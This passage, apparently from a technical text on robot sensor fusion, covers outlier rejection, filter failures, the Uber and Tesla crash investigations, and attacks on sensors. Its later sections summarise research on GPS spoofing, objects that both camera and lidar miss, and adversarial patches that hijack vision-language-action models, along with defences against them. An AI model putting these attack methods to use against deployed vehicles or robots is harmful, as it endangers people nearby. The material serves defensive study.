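Cameras need a further check because each pair of images yields hundreds of measurements, many of them wrong. To work out how it has moved between two frames, the robot matches points in one image with points in the next. Some matches pair two floor tiles that look alike, and others lie on a person walking by. The standard remedy is RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published in 1981:

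1. Draw the smallest random sample of matches that determines the motion, which is five for a calibrated camera.
2. Compute the motion from that sample.
3. Count how many of the other matches agree with this motion within a set tolerance.
4. Repeat, keep the motion with the most support, and refit it to all the matches that agree.

A sample of correct matches gives roughly the right motion, which the other correct matches then confirm. Wrong matches rarely agree with one another. If a fraction $w$ of the matches is correct and each sample contains $s$ of them, the number of draws needed to get at least one clean sample with probability $p$ is

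$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^s)}$$

For $p$ = 99% and $s$ = 5, this gives 26 draws if 70% of the matches are correct, 146 if half are, and 1,893 if only 30% are.

RANSAC assumes that outliers don't fit a single motion, but the points on a large cart rolling past the camera do. If 140 of 200 matched points lie on the cart, the largest consistent set describes the cart's motion, and RANSAC estimates that the robot is moving when it is standing still. This estimate is inconsistent with the wheel encoder and inertial sensor readings, so a later check can still detect the error.

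### Gating

Gating relies on the normalised squared innovation, which scales the innovation $\tilde z$ by its covariance $S$:

$$d^2 = \tilde z^\top S^{-1} \tilde z$$

For a measurement with one component, $d^2$ is the squared innovation divided by its expected variance. If the filter is calibrated and the errors are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution for correct readings. 95% of these readings then have a $d^2$ below 3.84 if the measurement has one component, or below 5.99 if it has two.

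In the earlier example, the ultrasonic sensor and the laser together put the wall at 11.6 metres with variance 0.8 m². Suppose a third sensor with variance 1 m² now reports 20 metres. The innovation is 8.4 metres and its expected variance is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so

$$d^2 = \frac{8.4^2}{1.8} = 39.2$$

This is ten times the limit, so the filter rejects the reading. If it had accepted the reading, the gain of 0.44 would have moved the estimate to 15.3 metres, and the variance would have fallen to 0.44 m². The next correct laser reading of 12 metres would then score about 6.4, even after the motion model adds 0.3 m² of variance, and the gate would reject it.

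In this example the gate accepts readings between about 9.0 and 14.2 metres, but its width depends on the uncertainty of the filter's estimate. If the robot had just started and the variance of that estimate were 20 m², the same 20-metre reading would score 3.4 and pass. This is reasonable because when the filter has almost no information about the wall, there is no basis for rejecting a reading.

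The designer also has to choose the limit. A 95% gate discards one correct reading in twenty, which matters little if the next one arrives a fraction of a second later. A 99% gate discards one in a hundred, but here it accepts errors of up to 3.5 metres instead of 2.6.

### Limiting the pull of outliers

A gate either uses a reading in full or ignores it. Factor graphs and some filters instead use a loss function that limits how strongly an outlier can pull on the estimate. With the usual squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the residual $r$ (here measured in standard deviations of the sensor), so the worst readings have the most influence. Peter Huber's loss function from 1964 is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

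$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & |r| \le k \\ k|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & |r| > k \end{cases}$$

The pull is the slope of this function, so it never exceeds $k$. With the Cauchy loss, $\tfrac{c^2}{2}\log(1+r^2/c^2)$, the pull grows until the residual reaches $c$ and then declines. The table shows the estimated distance to the wall after the third sensor's reading, with the conventional settings $k$ = 1.345 and $c$ = 2.385.

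| Third reading | Squared loss | 95% gate | Huber loss | Cauchy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 12.2 m | 12.2 m | 12.2 m | 12.2 m |
| 15 m | 13.1 m | 11.6 m | 12.7 m | 12.6 m |
| 20 m | 15.3 m | 11.6 m | 12.7 m | 12.1 m |

The methods give similar results for the ordinary reading. Their difference is most useful at 15 metres, where either the reading or the estimate may be wrong. The gate discards the reading, while the loss functions let it move the estimate part of the way.

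Huber's loss limits the effect of a bad reading but never removes it. The estimate moves by 1.1 metres whether the faulty sensor reports 20 metres or 200, and a sensor that keeps reporting 200 will keep biasing the estimate. The Cauchy loss suppresses such readings almost completely, but the optimisation can then have several local solutions, and a poor starting point may lead to the wrong one.

### Running without a failed sensor

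If the filter keeps rejecting one sensor's readings, the designer will want the system to switch that sensor off, but the system first has to work out which sensor is at fault. When two sensors disagree, the system needs a third sensor or the motion model to tell which one is wrong. One common design runs several filters in parallel, each leaving out a different sensor. If only the filter without the laser fits its remaining data, the laser is probably faulty.

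The filter can then replace the missing measurement with a prediction from a physical model. If a wheel encoder breaks, the filter can predict the wheel's motion from the motor commands and a model of the wheels. The racing drone MonoRace uses a model of its flight to handle inertial-sensor faults.

Such a substitute works only briefly. If a drone's model is wrong about its acceleration by 0.5 m/s², its position estimate is off by 25 centimetres after one second and by more than 6 metres after five. That may still be enough time to pass through a burst of vibration or to land. The filter also has to raise its process noise while it relies on the model. Otherwise, the policy receives a worsening estimate with an unchanged margin of error.

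### Faults that pass the checks

Gating works only if the filter's uncertainty estimate is roughly right. If the wheels of the robot on the wet floor slip by 20 centimetres every second instead of 10, the error without a gate levels off at about 1.9 metres. With a 95% gate, the filter rejects any reading more than about 2.1 metres from its prediction. As the error grows towards that limit, the filter discards around half of the correct readings, including the ones that would have corrected it most. The remaining corrections cannot offset the slip, and soon the filter rejects nearly every reading.

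The filter does not recover by itself. Its stated variance grows by only 0.01 m² with each rejected reading, so after a minute the gate has widened to only about 2.6 metres, while the slip has added another 12 metres of error. The gate has made a mediocre estimate much worse, although the position sensor worked correctly throughout.

The usual safeguard is to monitor the rejections. A long run of them suggests the estimate is wrong, and the software can respond by enlarging the covariance or restarting the filter. A more sensitive test averages $d^2$ over a window. For a calibrated filter with one-component measurements, the average over 20 readings should lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of cases.

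Slow drift causes the opposite problem, because the filter accepts data it should reject. Suppose the robot relies on a laser with variance 1 m² whose readings drift by 5 centimetres every second, and the motion model adds 0.3 m² of variance per step. The estimate follows the drift, so the average innovation is about 12 centimetres, far inside a gate of about 2.6 metres. After 100 seconds the estimate is off by almost 5 metres. The gate would almost certainly have rejected a sudden error of that size. An attacker can exploit this by keeping each false reading inside the gate.

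Averaging the innovations would eventually expose the drift, but noise would hide it for about 18 minutes in this example. A second sensor that doesn't drift helps much more, because the difference between the two sensors grows as fast as the drift, reaching 5 metres after 100 seconds.

That defence fails if the sensors share the fault, so how independently the sensors fail matters more than how many there are. Two cameras facing the same way lose contrast in the same low sun. Sensors can also share a power supply, a clock or a wrong entry in the map. When two of three sensors are wrong in the same way, a majority vote removes the correct one, and the agreement between the other two makes the result look reliable.

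### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its software computed explicit tracks of surrounding objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the sensors had detected her in time, the radar 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before.

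The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded her tracking history, leaving only one position to predict from, and after most of these resets the software predicted that she would stay where she was. At a normal walking pace she would have covered more than 5 metres in four seconds, far more than the error of a lidar measurement. The data therefore showed that she was crossing the road, but the estimator kept deleting the earlier positions it needed to infer this.

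The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) when it hit her.

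The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The software failure is still instructive because it happened despite several kinds of sensor and an explicit estimator. An object's position and speed do not change when a classifier relabels it, so an estimator can keep a single track for the object and store its class probabilities alongside.

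Uber later revised its software to keep the tracking history through such changes and removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed.

### Noticing that a camera cannot see

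A gate can test only the readings that arrive. If low sun washes out the image of a car ahead, the detector may output nothing, leaving the gate no innovation to test. A filter that was already tracking the car can keep predicting its position, with growing uncertainty. If the camera never detected the car, the estimate shows an empty road.

The system therefore needs a separate way to judge the condition of its sensors. For a camera, it can measure contrast, count saturated pixels or check how many points it tracks from frame to frame. A system with only cameras must rely on evidence from the images, but other kinds of sensor make the problem easier to detect. For example, if lidar detects an object that is missing from the image, that is direct evidence of a problem with the camera.

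False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose a camera is dangerously degraded for one minute in every thousand, and the monitor catches 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of normal ones. Then only about 9% of its alarms are real. A driver who gets eleven warnings for each real problem will probably start to ignore them, and a car that brakes at every warning creates a new hazard.

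### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

The most prominent test of these ideas is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that detects the road ahead with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who must supervise the car throughout.

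The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, including one death and one injury. The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023. A Tesla running FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Tesla settled with her family in June 2026.

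In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both cases fit the problem above, because an estimator still has a prediction for a vehicle it has lost track of but none for a vehicle it never detected.

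Tesla started work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it, and it is also concerned about the updated version. It suspects that the crash count is too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. Six more recent incidents are under analysis.

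On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a different remedy, a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Better processing of the raw sensor signal could plausibly recover detail from a badly exposed image, but it would help less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

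The regulator followed up on 2 July 2026 with a letter of 24 questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked for the detection system's counts of true and false alarms, the delay between the onset of poor visibility and a warning, and the distances at which the hardware can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another question was what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA also quoted a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether this is accurate.

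The question in NHTSA's letter that attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA already has the document, which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency asks for the related communications, test records and safety assessments, and calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Electrek (2026), a news site that has been critical of Tesla's approach, argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but concedes that it doesn't know the contents.

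Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". No recall or other outcome had become public by early December 2026.

### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Musk objects to extra sensors mainly because they can contradict the cameras, and the software must then choose which reading to use. He has said that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla turned off its radars to make its cars safer. In theory, an additional sensor cannot make the best estimate worse if the filter correctly models that sensor's errors. Musk's argument therefore depends on how well engineers can model those errors in practice.

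Tesla had this difficulty with the radar it removed. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, showed examples in a 2021 talk. In one, a car ahead braked hard and the radar repeatedly lost and regained track of it. In another, the radar's poor vertical resolution made a bridge hard to distinguish from a stationary obstacle, and the fused system slowed the car unnecessarily. A sensor whose errors are frequent, large and hard to predict can do more harm than good, particularly if the cameras are already accurate in most conditions.

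Tesla can also point out that humans drive using their eyes, and that unnecessary braking is a safety problem too. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation into unexpected braking in some 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That result is mildly reassuring about Tesla's false alarms, but it doesn't establish whether removing radar increased or reduced them.

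Several Tesla engineers warned against removing radar, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Musk reportedly conceded in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no adequate radar existed (快科技, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, 2026). Electrek says such radars have been widely available for years. If so, the problems in Karpathy's examples are a weaker reason for leaving radar out today than they were in 2021.

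In an August 2026 talk reported in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov accepted part of Tesla's case for using cameras alone, calling it a reasonable choice for an assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he argued that driverless cars must be far safer than people, and that for them "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early." Each additional nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the last, and rare conditions like dust and glare cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

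Dolgov gave the example of a dust storm in Phoenix in which the lidar identified a pedestrian while the cameras could barely see anything. Waymo also processes each kind of sensor separately before fusing the results, which partly answers Musk's question about conflicts, since a fault in the camera processing doesn't necessarily affect the lidar's detections. Carscoops reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver, compared with 380,000 for Tesla. This shows that a car with many sensors can operate without a driver at scale, but not that the sensors are the reason, because Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in many other ways, including their maps and where they operate.

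NHTSA's investigation does not isolate the effect of having fewer sensors either. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which a better monitor might fix without new hardware. A car with radar could have the same defect if its software ignored disagreement between its sensors. The nine incidents have no comparison group of similar cars with radar, and the crash data are too incomplete to calculate a reliable crash rate per mile. The drivers' attention also affected the outcomes. Radar would probably have helped track some of the vehicles that the system lost, since glare does not affect it and dust affects it little, but that is an inference from physics.

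Tesla may hold more direct evidence. NHTSA asked it for any validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 switch to cameras, and for comparisons between versions of the system. Tests of the same cars with and without radar would come much closer to measuring what radar contributed. Tesla needed the extra six weeks to answer several of NHTSA's requests, including the one for validation work.

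## Deliberate attacks on sensors

The checks in the last section catch faulty readings because these usually disagree with the filter's predictions or with other sensors. An attacker can choose false readings that agree with the predictions, or corrupt several sensors so that their readings match. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) explains why the usual methods for handling faults are unsuited to attacks. Robust control assumes that disturbances are bounded, and stochastic estimation assumes that they follow a probability distribution. An attacker's false data need not satisfy either assumption. Fault detection typically runs one test per type of failure, but there are too many possible combinations of attacked sensors to test each one. The paper therefore assumes nothing about the false data and limits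 only the number of sensors the attacker controls.

### How many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate

The basic model has no noise. The state evolves as $x_t = Ax_{t-1}$, and $p$ sensors report

$$z_t = Cx_t + a_t$$

Entry $i$ of $a_t$ is zero if sensor $i$ is intact and can be any number if it is corrupted. The attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of at most $q$ sensors.

In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) express the limit as a stronger form of observability. The estimator can always recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable after losing any $2q$ sensors.

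The factor of two comes from ambiguity about which sensors are corrupted. Suppose two states both explain the readings, one if the sensors in group 1 are corrupted and the other if those in group 2 are, where each group has at most $q$ sensors. The sensors outside both groups are intact under either explanation, so their readings must fit both states. If those sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same. Otherwise, an attacker can make two different states fit the readings in this way.

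When several sensors measure the same quantity, an estimator can reliably recover the correct value only if fewer than half of them are corrupted. For example, if three sensors measure the distance to a wall 12 metres away and one is corrupted and reports 20, the readings are 12, 12 and 20, and only 12 is consistent with a single corrupted sensor. If two are corrupted, the readings could be 12, 20 and 20, and the estimator would choose 20. Five sensors can tolerate two corrupted ones because the three correct readings still form a majority. Four sensors can tolerate only one, the same as three, although a two-against-two tie reveals that something is wrong.

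That limit assumes the sensors can replace one another. Suppose the delivery robot has two position sensors and three wheel encoders. Removing the two position sensors leaves only speed readings, from which the robot cannot determine its position, so it cannot correct even one corrupted sensor out of five. If one position sensor is shifted by 5 metres from the start, the robot can detect that the two disagree, but the encoder readings are consistent with both. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all choices of $A$ and $C$ reach the maximum of just under half, but their result concerns matrices with arbitrary entries. The matrices for real robots have many entries that are exactly zero, such as an encoder's response to position.

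Finding the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation. The exact method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data, a problem that is NP-hard in general. With five sensors and up to two corrupted, there are 16 sets to check, but with 20 sensors and up to nine corrupted, there are 431,910. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors with discrepancies. When several sensors measure the same quantity at one moment, the resulting estimate is the median of their readings.

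The shortcut can fail where the exact search succeeds. For example, suppose the estimator divides each discrepancy by the sensor's typical error, and one of three sensors is three times as precise as the other two. A false reading from that sensor then outweighs the two correct readings by three to two.

With noise, no method recovers the state exactly. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the $2q$ condition for exact recovery only for systems without sensor or process noise. A median still limits the error an attacker can cause, which a plain average does not. If three sensors each have a standard deviation of 1 metre and an attacker pushes one far too high, the median becomes the larger of the two intact readings, which is on average 0.56 metres too high. With two of five sensors corrupted, the bias is at most 0.85 metres on average.

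Most robots are nonlinear, but *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to differentially flat systems, a class that includes common models of quadrotors and wheeled robots. Fawzi and colleagues also provided some theoretical support for the modular design, which puts a resilient estimator in front of an ordinary controller. They showed that, in the noise-free linear model, if some controller can stabilise a system despite attacks on its sensors, an estimator can also recover the system's state despite those attacks.

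### False data that passes the checks

Most robots run a Kalman filter with a gate instead of a search over sets of sensors. An attacker who knows the filter's current prediction can keep each false reading just inside the gate. In the earlier example of a robot that relies on a single laser, the gate accepts innovations of up to 2.6 metres and the gain is 0.42, so each false reading can move the estimate by 1.1 metres. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, and the gate moves with it, so the total error can grow without limit.

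Further tests slow such an attack. Innovations that always lie at the edge of the gate would fail the test that averages $d^2$ over a window. An attacker could pass that test by keeping every innovation at one standard deviation, always in the same direction, which would still move the estimate by 0.55 metres per second. A test of whether the innovations average to zero would catch this, forcing the attacker to slow down again.

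A second, intact sensor can help much more, depending on which sensor the attacker controls. This example adds the ultrasonic sensor, with variance 4 m², and leaves out real noise for simplicity. If the attacker controls the ultrasonic sensor, the laser pulls the estimate back at every step, and the error levels off at about 1.1 metres. If the attacker controls the laser, the ultrasonic corrections are too weak to stop the error from growing. After six seconds the estimate is 4.4 metres off, so the correct ultrasonic readings fall outside their 4.2-metre gate and the filter discards them. The error then grows by about a metre per second, as it would with the laser alone.

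The filter reports almost the same margin of error throughout the attack as before it, because its covariance does not depend on the measured values. A policy that slows down when the reported uncertainty rises would therefore get no warning.

Some false data is undetectable even in principle. If only the corrupted sensors respond to some direction of the state, the attacker can imitate a real change in that direction by producing exactly the readings that another possible state would produce. In the noise-free model, detection of $q$ corrupted sensors is guaranteed only if the state remains observable after any $q$ sensors are removed. Detection requires less redundancy than correction, so two equivalent sensors are enough to detect an attack on one of them.

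### Spoofed satellite positioning

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how well fusion protects a self-driving car against spoofing, in which an attacker makes a satellite receiver report a false position. Their main target was the localization software of Baidu's Apollo driving system, which uses a Kalman filter with a gate to combine satellite positioning, inertial data and a position found by matching lidar scans to a map. They assumed an attacker in a following car who could control the reported satellite position and track the victim's true one, but could not see inside the filter. The tests used recorded sensor data and a simulator, with no attacks on real cars.

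They first searched for the false positions that would move the estimate furthest within ten seconds. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the worst error was 7.6 cm. The gate kept the effect of the first false reading small, and five lidar corrections arrived before the next false reading. On a real four-minute recording, the error stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of them it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially, because the filter had begun to reject the lidar as an outlier. These windows tended to occur when the filter's estimate was uncertain and the lidar matching reported high uncertainty. The satellite position then got most of the weight, as the laser did in the example above.

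Shen and colleagues then built an attack that exploits such moments. On each of the six recordings, it pushed the car off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91%. On the recording where they also tested random false positions, those succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts. The 97% and 91% figures use the best attack settings for each recording, which a real attacker would not know. Settings chosen in advance from other drives succeeded in 84% and 81% of attempts.

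Fusion did make the car harder to attack, since crude spoofing nearly always failed against Apollo's filter. But with two less accurate open-source filters, whose ordinary errors exceeded a metre, random spoofing pushed the car off the road more than 95% of the time. Apollo's was the only production-grade filter available to the researchers, so the results don't show whether other companies' cars had the same weakness.

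### Objects that both camera and lidar miss

Spoofing corrupts one source, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* whether one physical object could defeat both a camera and a lidar. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the perception models, and slightly altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. Changing an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points, whereas a sticker has little effect on the lidar points.

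The attacks targeted neural networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could have recovered it. The attacks succeeded in 91% to 100% of the 100 recorded driving scenes used for each object. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 8%.

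The physical tests were more limited. With a lidar on a real car, the network missed a full-size printed block in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99. Another test used both sensors, with a cone and road at roughly one-seventh scale. The altered cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions, and the normal cone at one. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and always stopped for the normal one.

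The sensors still received light and laser pulses from the cone, but the networks that turn this data into objects failed to detect it, so an estimator downstream had no detection to fuse or reject. A check for any solid object in the car's path, whatever its class, might be harder to defeat, but the experiments did not include one. The defences they did include were weak. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, and retraining one of the camera networks with altered objects reduced it to 69% in a separate test.

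### Learned fusion with one attacked input

Apollo and Autoware combined their detections by fixed rules. An end-to-end policy can learn how to combine sensor data, and might learn to ignore a corrupted input. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues tested this in *AD2* on TransFuser and InterFuser, two simulated driving agents that combine camera and lidar data inside a neural network. They attacked only the camera images, with blur, electromagnetic interference or added ghost objects, and assumed no access to the agents' internals. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, although the lidar data was intact. InterFuser also outputs a readable map of surrounding objects, but computes it from the same fused features. *AD2* proposes a separate detector that looks for inconsistencies across space and time.

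Training does not reward a network for cross-checking its inputs if those inputs always agree. Karren Yang and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by training fusion models to identify the input that is inconsistent with the others and reduce its influence. This made the models more robust to attacks on a single input without reducing their accuracy on clean data. By the counting argument above, such a method needs at least three inputs to tell which one is wrong.

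How well a defense works also depends on the attacks used to train it. *Understanding Adversarial Vulnerabilities and Emergent Patterns in Multimodal RL* describes a small study of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A network trained to clean up attacks on all the robot's inputs at once gave much less protection when the attacker altered only the joint-angle inputs or only the velocity inputs. These narrower attacks were also harder to detect. With stronger perturbations, a trained detector was 99% accurate when both angles and velocities were attacked, 88% for velocities alone and 82% for angles alone.

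Attacks on the angles did more damage than attacks on the velocities. The study attributes this to the angles' larger share of the input, but it lists 14 velocities and 12 angles. A more likely explanation is that the policy relied more on the angles.

### Attacks on vision-language-action models

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to vision-language-action models (VLAs). The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found that 29 of 58 recorded attacks started with perception or sensors. According to the survey, errors can grow over time in a robot, unlike in an image classifier, because each wrong action changes what the robot sees next.

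The usual attack is a patch, an image pattern optimised to make the model fail. *VLAGuard* (2026) describes the problem as physical attention hijacking, in which something placed in the scene draws the model's attention away from its task. An unfamiliar object in view may cause some of the damage by itself, so experiments need a random patch for comparison.

Attackers have needed less and less knowledge of the model. According to *When Alignment Fails* (2025), the first adversarial patches required full access to the VLA. The attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) requires access only to the visual encoder, the part that processes images. In *Phantom Menace* (2025), Lu, Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model. They simulated six kinds of physical interference with cameras and two with microphones, and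 confirmed the results on a real robot arm. All four VLAs they tested were vulnerable, though how vulnerable depended on the task and the attack.

A single patch may not work on every vision-language-action model (VLA). *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, describes a patch designed for VLAs of unknown architecture. When another group prepared such a patch for the VLA π0 on one set of tasks and tested it on four sets, average success fell only from 92% to 76%. The same patch method reduced OpenVLA's success to zero.

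Several groups have tried adversarial training, which adds attacked data to the training set. It improved robustness in both *Phantom Menace* and the model-agnostic study, but it can have side effects. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), who attacked VLAs with targeted lighting in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, warn that making a model robust to changes in illumination can make it insensitive to colour. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to identify objects by colour, such as when picking up a yellow block.

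Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use a second sensor instead. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb the model's perception of its own arm. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) targets this perception directly. But a robot also has joint sensors, which a patch cannot affect. The defence has four steps:

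1. Calculate from the joint angles, the arm's geometry and the camera's calibration where the arm should appear in the image.
2. Find where the model's visual features place the arm.
3. Raise an alarm if the two locations are too far apart.
4. Mask the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch until it falls below the threshold or reaches a limit on masking.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The simulated results are averages over four sets of tasks, and the last row covers 20 trials per condition.

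| Model and attack | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 68 | 2 | 62 |
| OpenVLA, second arm added to the image | 68 | 4 | 60 |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 92 | 21 | 89 |
| π0, second arm added to the image | 92 | 45 | 83 |
| OpenVLA on a real arm, patch | 95 | 25 | 80 |

The defence barely affected performance when there was no attack. It outperformed image-only detectors most clearly on the added arm, which looks natural. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five image-only detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.78 on OpenVLA, and the joint-sensor check scored 0.97.

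π0 already receives the joint readings as an input, yet the attacks still worked on it. Access to an intact sensor was therefore not enough. The improvement came from an explicit comparison between that sensor and the camera, even though the policy continued to act on images rather than on a state estimate.

### When extra sensors help

An extra sensor adds protection only if the attack on the others does not affect it too. Patches do not affect joint sensors, which measure angles inside the arm, but the altered cone affected both camera and lidar. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or cameras at very different angles, but note that an object's shape also affects radar and that radar detection also relies on neural networks.

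The fusion rule must also limit the influence of any single sensor. Weighting sensors by their stated precision is optimal for random noise, but it gives the most influence to whichever source currently seems most certain, and an attacker may control that source. Using a median or capping each sensor's influence reduces this risk, but makes the estimate somewhat less accurate when nobody is attacking. The system can also raise an alarm when sensors persistently disagree, instead of discarding the outlier. Shen and colleagues recommend checking the fused position against camera-based lane detection, which should show that the car is leaving its lane. They add that this would only detect the attack. A car that can no longer rely on its position estimate may have to stop in a motorway lane because it cannot safely find the hard shoulder.

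Finally, the model that links the sensors has to be hard to satisfy with false data. A loose motion model allows a false drift of half a metre per second, as in the laser example. The arm's geometry is much stricter, because each set of joint angles allows only one position in the image. Wang and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew their detector and optimised patches to evade it. The patches that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and the check covers only the arm. If a patch made the robot misjudge the position of the bowl it was reaching for, the arm could still appear exactly where the joint sensors put it, and the detector would miss the attack.

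## Formats for passing on an uncertain estimate

After fusing and checking its measurements, the estimator has to send the policy a result, which can range from a single best guess to a full probability distribution over possible states. Most systems send something in between, and the format limits which kinds of uncertainty the policy can respond to.

### One vehicle, two possible lanes

Suppose a self-driving car's radar detects a stopped vehicle far ahead on a road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. The radar measures distance well but direction poorly, so its reading and a map of the lanes leave two equally likely positions, one in the middle of each lane. These are 1.75 metres to either side of the lane line, and within each lane the position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

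A **point estimate** is a single position. If a vehicle is equally likely to be in either of two adjacent lanes, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, which lies on the line between them, where the vehicle almost certainly isn't. The estimator could pick one of the lanes instead, but it would be wrong half the time. In both cases, the policy receives no information about the uncertainty.

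A **mean with a covariance** adds a margin of error. The variance across the road is 1.75² + 0.3² ≈ 3.15 m², so the 95% interval reaches 3.5 metres to either side and covers both lanes. A cautious policy would rightly slow down. But the Gaussian still peaks on the lane line. It gives a 22% probability that the vehicle's centre is within half a metre of the line, but the correct figure is about 1 in 65,000.

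The **information form** sends $Y = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $y = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$ in place of the covariance and mean. The content is the same, but the receiver can fuse independent estimates by adding their $Y$ matrices and their $y$ vectors. Setting $Y$ to zero also expresses complete ignorance, which would need an infinite variance in the ordinary form. However, the receiver has to invert $Y$ to find a position, which is impossible if there is no information in some direction.

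A **mixture** is a weighted list of Gaussians, here one per lane with weight 0.5 each. If a camera then puts the vehicle 1 metre to the left of the line, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the mixture's probability for the left lane rises to 96%, and the position within that lane stays near its centre. The single Gaussian moves to 0.76 metres left of the line, so the vehicle appears to straddle both lanes. Each fusion with another two-part mixture doubles the number of parts, so designers drop unlikely parts and merge similar ones, although merging the two lanes here would bring back the single Gaussian on the line.

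**Particles** can represent a belief of any shape. But if the filter keeps drawing new particles from the old ones and no measurement favours either lane, the split between the lanes drifts at random until every particle is in the same lane. The estimate then shows a certainty that no measurement supports. With 1,000 particles and independent draws, this takes about 1,400 rounds on average, or 70 seconds at 20 rounds per second. Better sampling schemes slow the drift.

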